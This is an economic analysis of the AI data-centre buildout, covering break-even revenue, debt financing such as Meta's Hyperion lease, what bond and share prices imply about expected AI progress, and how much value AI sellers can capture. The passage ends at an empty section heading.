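For the price of a data centre, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $28 billion of that, buildings for $11 billion and power infrastructure for $2 billion. Say that the computing equipment lasts five years and the rest twenty, that both lose value evenly, and that investors want 10%. In its first year the campus must earn

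28/5 + 13/20 + 0.10 × 41 = 5.6 + 0.65 + 4.1 ≈ $10.4 billion

before electricity and staff. The table shows how this changes with shorter equipment lives and a higher return, in billions of dollars.

| Equipment life and required return | Loss of value, equipment | Loss of value, buildings and power | Return to investors | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 10% | 5.6 | 0.65 | 4.1 | 10.4 |
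| 4 years, 10% | 7.0 | 0.65 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| 5 years, 15% | 5.6 | 0.65 | 6.15 | 12.4 |
| 4 years, 15% | 7.0 | 0.65 | 6.15 | 13.8 |

The required revenue falls after the first year because investors need a return only on the value that remains. A campus that earned the same amount every year would need about $8.9 billion a year. But rents for ageing chips tend to fall as better ones come out. If income from the computing equipment fell by 20% a year, the campus would have to earn about $12.1 billion in its first year to make up for the later decline.

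### From one campus to the whole buildout

Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 draft projects that 183 gigawatts of new capacity will open in the United States by 2032. At $10.4 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would need about $1.9 trillion in revenue a year. This figure is rough because some campuses would be past their expensive first year by then, and later ones would probably cost more to build.

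The draft's own estimate of the revenue needed is $3.725 trillion a year, or 9.2% of projected US GDP in 2032. The economist Hanno Lustig lists the inputs in an article summarised by Edward Conard. Construction costs $8.54 trillion, or $9.61 trillion after allowing for the return on money tied up during construction. Computing equipment makes up 68% of the cost and lasts six years, the rest lasts twenty, and investors want a 10% return. Covering the cost and that return in equal yearly payments takes about $1.86 trillion a year, almost the same as the rough figure. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that running costs take half of revenue, which doubles the revenue needed.

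Allowing half of revenue for running costs may be fair for a full cloud service, but it looks high for a company that simply rents out chips. Electricity is a small part of those costs. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt used all year costs about $700 million. The rest of the allowance would have to go on things like staff, software, maintenance, sales and taxes. If 80% of revenue were left after running costs, the same buildings and equipment would need $2.3 trillion in revenue a year. Van Nieuwerburgh also tried other margins and returns, and the results ranged from $2.29 trillion to $6.72 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

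An October revision lowered the main estimate of the revenue needed to $3.55 trillion, for 188 gigawatts of capacity and nearly $9 trillion of investment. The estimate would be $5.7 trillion if the equipment lasted only three years, and $5.38 trillion if only a third of revenue were left after running costs (EconoTimes, *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity*, 2026).

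Firms can cancel later projects if revenue disappoints, so the trillions needed in 2032 apply to the whole plan, not to the data centres already built. The September draft starts from 509 gigawatts of planned projects and assumes that developers will never finish 227 gigawatts and will finish another 117 after 2032. In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, Greenstein (2026) objects that readers have mistaken a scenario for a prediction, and considers half the investment plausible. Half the capacity would need a bit under $1.8 trillion a year in revenue. That is still more than $1.6 trillion, the most generous of the earlier estimates of what AI short of human level would be worth to the US economy each year, though American data centres also have customers abroad.

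### What the largest firms need to earn

The best-known calculation for money already spent is by Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*. They found that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX had invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it, a gap of nearly $1 trillion. The six companies need another $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years to break even, and $3.8 trillion to earn the return they get on their existing businesses.

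Bernstein and Cummings reverse the net present value test. They take the investment as given and solve for the revenue that would repay it, discounting at each firm's average cost of raising money. The chips have to pay for themselves within five or six years, so much of the revenue has to come early. The firms would need $520–850 billion in the next year alone, about three to four and a half times what they made this year. If the six firms also spend the $5.7 trillion forecast for 2026 to 2030, they would need $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years. The lower figure is roughly what they earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

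Bernstein and Cummings conclude that AI is in a financial bubble. Their revenue estimate is the weakest part of their case because it relies on judgments such as how much of the new price to count as AI revenue when Microsoft adds an AI assistant to its office software and charges more. But even if true AI revenue since 2024 were double their estimate, the firms would still have spent about $650 billion more than they took in.

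Estimating AI spending also takes judgement. The $1.2 trillion figure seems to include most of what the six firms spent on long-lived assets of any kind. William Gildea and Azeem Azhar, who write the newsletter Exponential View, count only 64% of the hyperscalers' declared 2026 spending as AI. However, some of the firms' AI revenue is circular, because it comes from developers they partly own. Excluding that revenue would raise the amount they still need.

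Gains from internal uses, such as AI that improves Meta's advertising, are harder to count because they don't appear as AI revenue, but a fair test should include them. The investment firm Activant Capital argues that new revenue from such uses at Google and Meta almost immediately validates their spending. But Activant invests in the industry, and "almost immediately" is hard to reconcile with the recent fall in Meta's operating income. The gains would also have to be large. Bernstein and Cummings's figures imply AI revenue of about $180 billion this year, so reaching even the bottom of next year's range would take about $340 billion in internal gains that their figures leave out.

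Goldman Sachs lists the useful life of chips among the most critical assumptions in any estimate of the capital AI needs. A chip can stop being worth running years before it stops working, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Where power is scarce, an owner may scrap a working chip to make room for a better one. A shortage of new chips keeps old ones worth running for longer, as with the old chips that Oracle rented out again at higher prices. If computing equipment lasted eight years instead of five, the one-gigawatt campus would need about $8.3 billion in its first year instead of $10.4 billion. That reduction of a fifth helps, but it is small compared with the tripling of revenue that the firms need.

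### Lower estimates

Gildea and Azhar estimate that much less revenue is needed. In their high-investment case, AI equipment and buildings worth $3.5 trillion are in service by 2030. Revenue that year would have to cover $555 billion of depreciation on the chips, $216 billion of running costs and depreciation on the buildings, and about $525 billion for a 15% return, a total of $1.3 trillion.

This is a little over a third of Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, even with a higher return. It is lower partly because it stops two years earlier and assumes much less building. Gildea and Azhar also add up running costs directly instead of setting aside half of revenue for them.

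To reach $1.3 trillion, revenue would have to grow 7.4-fold, or 59% a year. That implies present revenue of about $175 billion, nearly the same as in Bernstein and Cummings's calculation. The two pairs therefore seem to agree about what AI earns now and differ mainly over what it has to earn later. Growth of 59% in a year is conceivable, since Google's cloud business has grown by 82% in a year, though Amazon's has grown by only 37%, and both sell much besides AI. Sustaining that growth for four years would be harder. The companies that rent the computing would also need $1.9–2.6 trillion in sales of their own to earn gross margins of 30% to 50%.

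J.P. Morgan's figure is lower still. It calculated that $650 billion a year would give a 10% return on the investment expected through 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. The consultancy Bain estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*. Bain assumed that the world would be investing a little over $500 billion a year in data centres by 2030. The five largest American firms together already invest well over that, so present plans probably need more revenue than Bain estimated.

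Even if the investment needs less revenue, firms may not earn enough. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) comes closest to a calculation in which the spending pays off. It projected nearly $4 trillion of capital spending by 2030 against just under $2 trillion of AI revenue. Yearly revenue would overtake spending around 2032, and the gains would far exceed the original investment by the middle of that decade. By 2032, however, the chips that firms bought in 2026 will be at or past the end of their planned lives. The forecast supports the idea that the AI industry will eventually be profitable, but today's chips could still lose money. Spending plans have also grown a lot since SiliconANGLE published the forecast.

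All these estimates leave open who would pay. Torsten Sløk, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared the forecasts of analysts who cover different industries. Those who follow technology companies expect the sector's yearly operating cash flow to rise by more than $1.2 trillion by 2028, to about $2.4 trillion. Those who follow the sector's customers expect much smaller increases for those companies. Sløk concludes that the two groups can't both be right, but they could be if customers paid for AI by cutting other costs, especially wages. For that to happen, AI would have to do a good deal of work that people do now.

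### Leases, debt and who bears the losses

Until recently, a firm could wait if its AI revenue came late, because it had paid for its data centres out of its own profits. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, dates the shift away from self-funding to late 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that in 2026 the five largest firms will spend $800.5 billion on capital, against $707.1 billion of cash from their operations. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements expect debt to fill a growing share of the gap (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*).

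Much of this borrowing takes place outside the technology firms. A developer or investment fund owns the data centre, and the technology firm leases it for a fixed rent. The owner borrows against that rent, usually through a company set up for the one project, so the lenders' claim is on the project's income. A large part of this project debt comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks or the public bond market.

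Van Nieuwerburgh describes in detail how Meta's Hyperion data centre was financed. The project has about two gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and in October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Debt therefore paid for about 90% of the project. Meta is the only tenant, with five consecutive four-year leases running from 2029 until the debt falls due in 2049. It may leave at the end of any lease, but if the owners then sell the property for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must pay the difference.

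Meta gets flexibility, and under American accounting rules neither the future leases nor the guarantee counts as debt on its balance sheet. But the venture pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow directly. The extra interest will cost Meta more than $5 billion in higher rent over the life of the debt. Such arrangements are common. The credit-rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments by the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets.

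Interest on Hyperion's debt is about $1.8 billion a year, due whether or not Meta's AI makes money. The $30 billion for two gigawatts is close to the cost of buildings and power alone, so it probably doesn't cover most of the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that technology firms generally buy computing equipment with their own money and borrow against the buildings. Meta would need three or four sets of chips to keep Hyperion in use until 2049, and each set would have to earn its own user cost.

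With so much debt, even a small fall in value can cause serious losses. Suppose a project costs $100, with $90 of debt and $10 from its owners. If its value falls by 10%, the owners lose everything they put in. If it falls by 30%, the lenders also lose $20 of their $90, unless a tenant has guaranteed the value. At Hyperion, Meta would bear much of that loss under its guarantee. Spreading the debt among funds, banks and insurers changes who loses, but it doesn't reduce the revenue the data centre has to earn.

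The lenders may also be less diversified than they look. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they get much of their computing through the hyperscalers, whose leases support loans on many buildings. If the two AI companies' sales fell short, the hyperscalers would need less space and might give up leased data centres before the ones they own, so many owners could lose their tenants at once. Wallstreetcn reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that structures of this kind have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, and that banks hold roughly half of it. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call this a danger to the whole financial system. But a project may default if it can't make its payments in 2030, even if AI revenue arrives in 2033.

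## What investment and market prices imply about expected progress

Break-even estimates give the revenue needed to repay the spending. Another approach is to assume that the firms are investing sensibly and ask how much progress they must expect. Wachter and Wachter do this with a model in which no firm knowingly invests at a loss. They conclude that AI would have to make the industry about 2.7 times as productive to justify the investment. That gain is very large, but far smaller than the gain from AI that could do most people's jobs.

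### From spending to productivity

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output is

Y = z^(2/3) K^(1/3)

where K is the value of its equipment and z is its productivity. A firm keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns only its user cost. When z rises, each dollar of equipment earns more, so the firm buys more of it until earnings per dollar fall back to the user cost. Those earnings depend only on the ratio of z to K, so K has to rise in the same proportion as z. If productivity doubles, the firm wants twice as much equipment. (This holds whatever return investors require, as long as that return hasn't changed.)

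Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year, and that the five largest firms' $155 billion of spending in 2022 just replaced what had worn out. The firms must then have owned 155/0.25 = $620 billion of equipment. If productivity rises by a factor G, they want 620 × G. In the model, they buy all the extra equipment in the first year and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three. Over four years they spend

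620 × (0.25 + (G − 1) + 0.75G)

Actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which gives

G = (2452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

The firms would then want about $1,670 billion of equipment. Only about $1,050 billion of the spending adds to what they own, and the rest replaces equipment that wears out.

A 2.7-fold rise in z has the same effect as giving the sector 2.7 times as many workers. Output rises by 93% at first and reaches 2.7 times its old level once the firms have installed the extra equipment.

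The result depends on what one counts. The table shows Wachter and Wachter's main estimate, their alternative with slower depreciation, and two other variations on the same method.

| Assumption | Implied productivity gain |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.7 times |
| Equipment and buildings lose 15% of their value a year | 2.2 times |
| Spending stops counting after 2026 | 2.0 times |
| Half of 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI, and that half stayed constant | 4.4 times |

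The third row matters because the unconfirmed estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the total. The fourth row allows for spending unrelated to AI, which makes the level of hyperscaler spending hard to interpret (Federal Reserve, 2026). By comparison, the increases in 2026 spending plans since June hardly change the answer.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter then add to their model a 50% chance that AI productivity rises another 2.7-fold in 2029, and again in 2030. The table gives the results by 2030, on top of the economy's ordinary growth.

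| Scenario | Further gains | Probability | Addition to GDP | Addition to yearly growth | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.7% | 2.8 points | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58.2% | 8.3 points | 39% |

The AI sector made up about 3% of GDP before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP. The effect grows quickly because each further gain multiplies a sector that is already bigger, but only the last scenario would be economically decisive.

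But the spending data support only the first gain. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances because they represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and assumed that later gains would be as large as the first. The last two rows therefore illustrate what could happen if progress continued, and aren't evidence of what the firms believe. Wachter and Wachter use "singularity" as a name for the highest-growth case, not for a particular level of AI ability.

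The moderate scenario's 5.4% gain matches the highest earlier estimate for AI that leaves people in their jobs, but it would take about seven years instead of ten.

### How far this is from human-level AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a future with millions of copies of an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Wachter and Wachter treat this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion a year together. That is about 22 times the $2.3 trillion a year they project for the AI sector after 2027. Reaching $52 trillion would take roughly three more 2.7-fold gains, one more than in the singularity scenario.

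The $52 trillion figure is probably too high, because each extra worker would add less than the one before. But even a third of it would be more than seven times the sector's projected output.

Given these numbers, firms could rationally invest this much without expecting human-level AI, if they expected AI to become far more useful while people still did most jobs.

AI short of human level may still not earn the money. A 2.7-fold gain means the sector sells well over $1 trillion a year more than before the boom, similar to the lower estimates of the revenue it needs. The model also counts only value that customers pay for. If customers kept most of the benefit, the technology would have to improve more than 2.7-fold.

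The same spending could also be a bet on a small chance of something much bigger. Suppose a firm sees a probability p that productivity will rise 22-fold next year, and otherwise expects no change. In Wachter and Wachter's model, it wants as much equipment as a firm that is certain of a 2.7-fold gain if

(1 − p) + p × 22^(2/3) = 2.69^(2/3)

which gives p ≈ 0.14. A one-in-seven chance of a gain on the scale of Amodei's vision would therefore justify the same investment as a much smaller gain that was certain. The spending totals can't show which of these the firms have in mind.

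### Bubbles and competition for the same customers

The inference fails if the firms are wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, and that customers may not want much more AI. The firms would then lose money on their investments, and some might go bankrupt. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* also says of the paper that the beliefs firms need for their spending to be rational may be false.

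Wachter and Wachter also discuss American railways, which eventually abandoned about 63% of their peak mileage. Most of this track was abandoned decades after the construction boom, when cars and motorways had taken over, and the railways had been very productive in the meantime. Unlike AI chips, though, railway track could still be useful if traffic took years to arrive.

Investment can also overstate the growth firms expect, because several of them may be building for the same customers. Suppose two firms each sell $100 of computing, and both correctly expect the market to grow from $200 to $300. If each expects to win all the new business, each doubles its capacity. Someone who looked only at their spending would wrongly conclude that they expected the market to double.

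Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each firm separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied gain is 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. (Microsoft has a higher figure than Meta, although in 2025 David Cahn thought Microsoft was the more cautious of the two.) These figures show that each firm must expect a large gain, but they don't answer the objection, because that gain can include customers its rivals are also counting on.

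The true gain could also be larger than the spending suggests, if cautious managers invest less than they should or if firms with market power hold back capacity to keep prices high. But with so many firms racing to build, overinvestment seems more likely.

### What fast growth should do to interest rates

Investors who have no stake in data centres also have to take a view of the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if they expected AI to transform the economy, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. The standard formula is

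r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having things sooner, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%.

Fear of human extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. In the online post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong about it.

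Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds at 2.7% in May 2026, which is consistent with ordinary growth under the formula above. Even if growth of 10% began only after 20 years, the average interest rate over the 30 years would be 5.7%.

But the formula leaves out uncertainty. People who dislike risk save more when the future is uncertain, which pushes rates down. Wachter and Wachter calculate the real rate on a perfectly safe asset in each of their scenarios, allowing for a 4% chance of another boom in each year after 2030. A higher risk-aversion number means people dislike uncertainty more.

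| Risk aversion | No AI boom | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity | AI becomes the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

If people are fairly risk-averse, interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point even when AI takes over the whole economy. Low rates are still evidence against a confident and widespread expectation of explosive growth. But the spending requires only the moderate scenario, which would raise rates by only about 0.2 percentage points, so low rates are almost useless for testing it.

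### Bond yields around new AI models

Changes in yields after AI news may be more informative than their level, which depends on many other things. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise if good news about AI raised growth expectations.

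Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around AI model releases. For some bonds, the average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points from 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their expected date for general AI closer. They showed no significant change around the other 13, when the expected date moved further away.

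These long windows overlap and can include other news. GPT-4, for example, was released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But leaving out any single date changes the size of the effect only slightly, and the evidence is stronger for windows of 15 trading days on each side.

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates the real interest rate that investors expect in the long run, after removing the extra return they demand for holding long-term bonds. Across three-day windows around 26 AI releases up to September 2025, four versions of this estimate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Over all days, the same estimates rose by about one percentage point or more from their lows in 2020 and 2021. The declines around AI releases suggest that AI news did not cause the overall rise.

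Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. One possible reason is that closed models leave more of the gains with a few companies, but there are too few releases to be sure.

### Why good news might lower yields

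Read literally, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. In a simple model that Andrews and Farboodi use, each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points over 30 releases, which is hard to believe. The fall could also mean that investors see less chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy so rich that money stops mattering. But the yearly probability of such an outcome would have to fall by almost three percentage points over the 30 releases, which is just as hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations.

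One reason interest rates might stay low even if investors expect AI to speed up growth is that the people who set bond prices may not be the people who gain from AI. If AI enriches shareholders and threatens wages, workers might save more in safe assets even while total output grows faster. In a model by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. AI might also make the rich richer, and because they save a larger share of their income, more money would go into bonds.

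Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax, so lenders would accept a lower yield. Even uncertainty about growth could help. In their calculation, a one-point rise in productivity growth adds 108% to the fundamental value of the debt, while a one-point fall removes only 87% (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI save the U.S. fiscal situation?*, 2026). Wachter and Wachter estimate that safer debt could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in rates. However, the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, which counts against this explanation.

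Nobody has established which explanation is right, so the fall in yields could mean that investors expect less growth, or that they expect much more growth with the gains going to a minority. Andrews and Farboodi cautiously conclude that investors take seriously the possibility of broad economic effects from AI.

Studies of this kind also measure only surprises. If investors already expected rapid progress, an impressive new model might not move prices. Both main studies end before 2026, so they don't cover the models that made the largest advances on the job-like tests described earlier.

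### What share prices add

Shares should respond to AI news more directly than bonds, because shares are claims on profits. Yet Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in either the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips.

Investors may still have taken the releases into account. A share's price depends on expected profits and on the return investors require for the risk. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI makes shares riskier, so investors require a higher return from them relative to safe assets. With risk aversion of 3, that extra return rises by about three percentage points if AI becomes the whole economy. Good news could therefore raise expected profits without raising share prices.

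The level of share prices seems to point to high expectations. If dividends grow at a steady rate for ever, the dividend yield (a year's dividends divided by the share price) equals the return investors require minus that growth rate. In May 2026, the S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06%. Wachter and Wachter assume a required return of about 8% after inflation, so

growth = 8% − 1.06% ≈ 7% a year

In their model, this corresponds to a 4% chance each year, after 2030, of another 2.7-fold gain in AI productivity.

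But long-run growth of 7% would be extraordinary, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumed 8% return. If investors accepted 6%, the implied growth would be about 5% a year and the chance of another gain about 3%. Companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. The calculation also attributes all the growth to AI, although the index includes banks, drug makers and supermarkets. High share prices are consistent with optimism about AI, but investors who accepted lower returns would pay the same prices while expecting much less progress.

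## How much of the value AI companies and their investors could keep

Economists use the term "value capture" for the share of AI's value that its sellers and their investors keep as income. That share depends mainly on what customers could do instead if a seller raised its price.

### Why wages are not AI's revenue

Suppose an employee costs a firm $100,000 a year, and a machine worker can do the same job for $20,000. That $20,000 consists of $5,000 for electricity and other running costs and $15,000 for the yearly cost of the equipment, including investors' 10% return. A company that was the only seller of machine workers could charge almost $100,000, because the firm's only alternative would be the employee. But if a second seller offered the same work for $90,000, the first could cut its price to $80,000, and the price would keep falling until it reached about $20,000. The firm would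 then save $80,000 a year. If the firm's own rivals used AI too, it would have to cut its prices, and most of the saving would go to its customers.

A price of $20,000 includes the return investors require, so competition alone doesn't make the investment a mistake, but building too much equipment could. Owners do better renting out installed equipment at any price above $5,000 than leaving it idle, so in a glut the price could fall well below what they need to recover the equipment's cost.

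Developers also have to recover the cost of creating the AI. A company that spends $10 billion on a new model and sells a million machine workers needs an extra $10,000 from each. A rival that got a similar model free wouldn't have that expense.

The world's wage bill is therefore a poor guide to what AI companies could earn. At $100,000 each, the 159 million jobs on US payrolls would cost $15.9 trillion a year, a little over half of US output. If machine workers took all those jobs at $20,000 each, their sellers would earn $3.2 trillion a year. That is less than the $3.55 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates American data centres will need in 2032.

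### How many jobs the revenue represents

The number of jobs AI must do to earn a given revenue is

jobs = revenue / (yearly cost of an employee × share of that cost the seller charges)

To earn $2 trillion a year from jobs that each cost $100,000 a year, sellers of AI would need it to do 20 million jobs if they charge the full wage, or 200 million if they charge a tenth of it. The table shows the number of jobs, in millions, for this revenue and for the revenue that Gildea and Azhar estimate is needed in 2030 ($1.3 trillion) and that Van Nieuwerburgh estimates is needed in 2032.

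| Price as a share of the wage | $1.3 trillion | $2 trillion | $3.55 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 26 | 40 | 71 |
| 20% | 65 | 100 | 178 |
| 10% | 130 | 200 | 355 |

In *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, Ivezic (2026) converts $2.5 trillion into jobs the same way and gets either 25 million or 250 million, depending on how much of the value AI firms keep.

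These figures are worker-equivalents, not predicted layoffs, because at a tenth of the wage, firms would buy a lot of work they would never have hired a person to do. AI companies also have customers outside the United States, though each job there would usually bring in less because wages are lower in most other countries.

AI companies can also earn money by helping people who keep their jobs. A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, found that American firms expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. That comes to about $280 billion for all private firms. Reaching $2 trillion this way would take about seven times as much spending, or nearly $15,000 per employee. A firm might spend that much on AI for a software engineer, but probably not for a cashier.

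If AI could do whole jobs, there might be enough machine workers to push their price far below human wages. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the agents that Epoch AI estimates could run on chips shipped through 2027 would supply as many working hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. If firms used all of that labor, sellers could earn $2 trillion a year by charging only $2,800 to $14,300 for the equivalent of each full-time employee. But the machine workers would compete with one another as well as with people, and human wages, which limit what sellers can charge, might fall too.

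### Falling prices

The price of AI is already falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

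The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter. At that rate, work that sells for $1 at launch costs just over a cent a year later, and customers would have to buy 75 times as much to keep the seller's revenue the same. After two years the decline slows to 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest a company can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

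Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Measurements based on test questions may also overstate the decline for real work, because the cost of a finished job includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the results.

AI developers' revenue has nevertheless grown, partly because customers keep moving to better models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines sales through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a website that sells access to hundreds of models. Models that were the best available in 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper, yet the average price customers paid per token had hardly changed. An AI developer can therefore keep its prices up, but only by replacing its product every few months.

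It's less clear that lower prices bring in more revenue. If a seller halves its price, customers have to more than double their use for revenue to rise. Demirer and colleagues found that a 1% price cut raised use by slightly more than 1%. But that estimate comes from comparing companies that sell the same model, so some of the extra use probably came from customers who switched sellers. Use across the whole market will probably rise less, at least until firms find new uses for cheap AI.

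### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies, sometimes more than 20, can sell the same one. This competition pushes its price toward the cost of computing. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability.

An open model can limit the price of a better closed one. Suppose a closed model does work worth $100,000 a year to a firm, while an open model does work worth $80,000 and costs $10,000. The open model leaves the firm $70,000 better off, so the firm won't pay more than $30,000 for the closed one. If the open model improves until its work is worth $95,000, the limit drops to $15,000, and the closed model's seller keeps much less of the value even though its model is still better.

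Despite the price difference, customers in 2025 mostly bought closed models. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for almost 80% of the tokens used on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and nearly 96% of the revenue, which implies that customers paid about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of worldwide spending on running AI models, and open models have gained a much larger share of its traffic since the study period.

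Open models may take revenue from closed ones without earning much for their own developers. China's leading AI companies release many open models, and the six highest-earning companies take in about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Stewart.

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks people exaggerate the threat from open models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that the leading developers are also making each level of performance cheaper. That should help them keep their customers, but it's only partly reassuring for their investors because it would mean cutting prices.

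### Nordhaus's 2%

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They kept about 7% when an innovation was new, but their extra profit from it then shrank by roughly 20% a year as competitors caught up.

The 2% includes only profit above the ordinary return on capital, so AI companies' revenue could be much more than 2% of the value they create. If AI produced $5 trillion a year of value beyond its costs, 2% would be $100 billion of extra profit. Customers would also pay enough to cover the equipment and an ordinary return on it, which could be trillions of dollars more.

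Nordhaus's estimate is therefore compatible with data centres breaking even. It is worse news for developers, who need profits above the cost of computing to pay for their research, and for shareholders who paid high prices because they expected exceptional profits. The estimate is an average over the whole economy, so AI companies could do much better or worse.

### What could keep prices above cost

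Scarcity is the clearest reason why AI's sellers might keep more of the value. Suppose there are enough chips for 10 million machine workers, and employers want 50 million. The price will rise until 40 million of those jobs are no longer worth automating, however little the machines cost to run. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as still greater than supply. Power shortages have a similar effect, and favour companies whose data centres already have a grid connection. But high prices also encourage everyone to build more capacity, so it is risky to use them to value equipment that will start running in three years.

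A technical lead also lets a developer charge more for as long as it lasts. In the 2025 data, the top model usually held its place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December had 20% of the market in August, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in the year. Many customers don't need the best model. Programmers mostly used models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones.

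The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed developers will always offer the most efficient models at a given cost, because they can design the model, its software tools and the computing systems to work together. This advantage could outlast any single model's lead. But "always" is a strong prediction for a market whose leader changed several times in a year.

Customers may also stay with a supplier because switching is troublesome. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those gave over 90% of their work to a single model. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took customers from older versions. These patterns could reflect difficulty switching or satisfaction with the product. An AI worker that had spent a year learning a firm's customers and rules would be harder to replace than today's models, unless the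 firm could transfer that knowledge to a rival's system.

A company could also keep its best AI for itself. If one developer's AI could design drugs that no other AI could, the developer might earn far more by owning the patents than by selling the design work. But if rivals had equally good AI, they could enter the same business and compete away the profits. Using AI internally works best for a company that already has something its rivals can't easily copy, such as Google's or Meta's advertising business.

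### Developers, data-centre owners and chip makers

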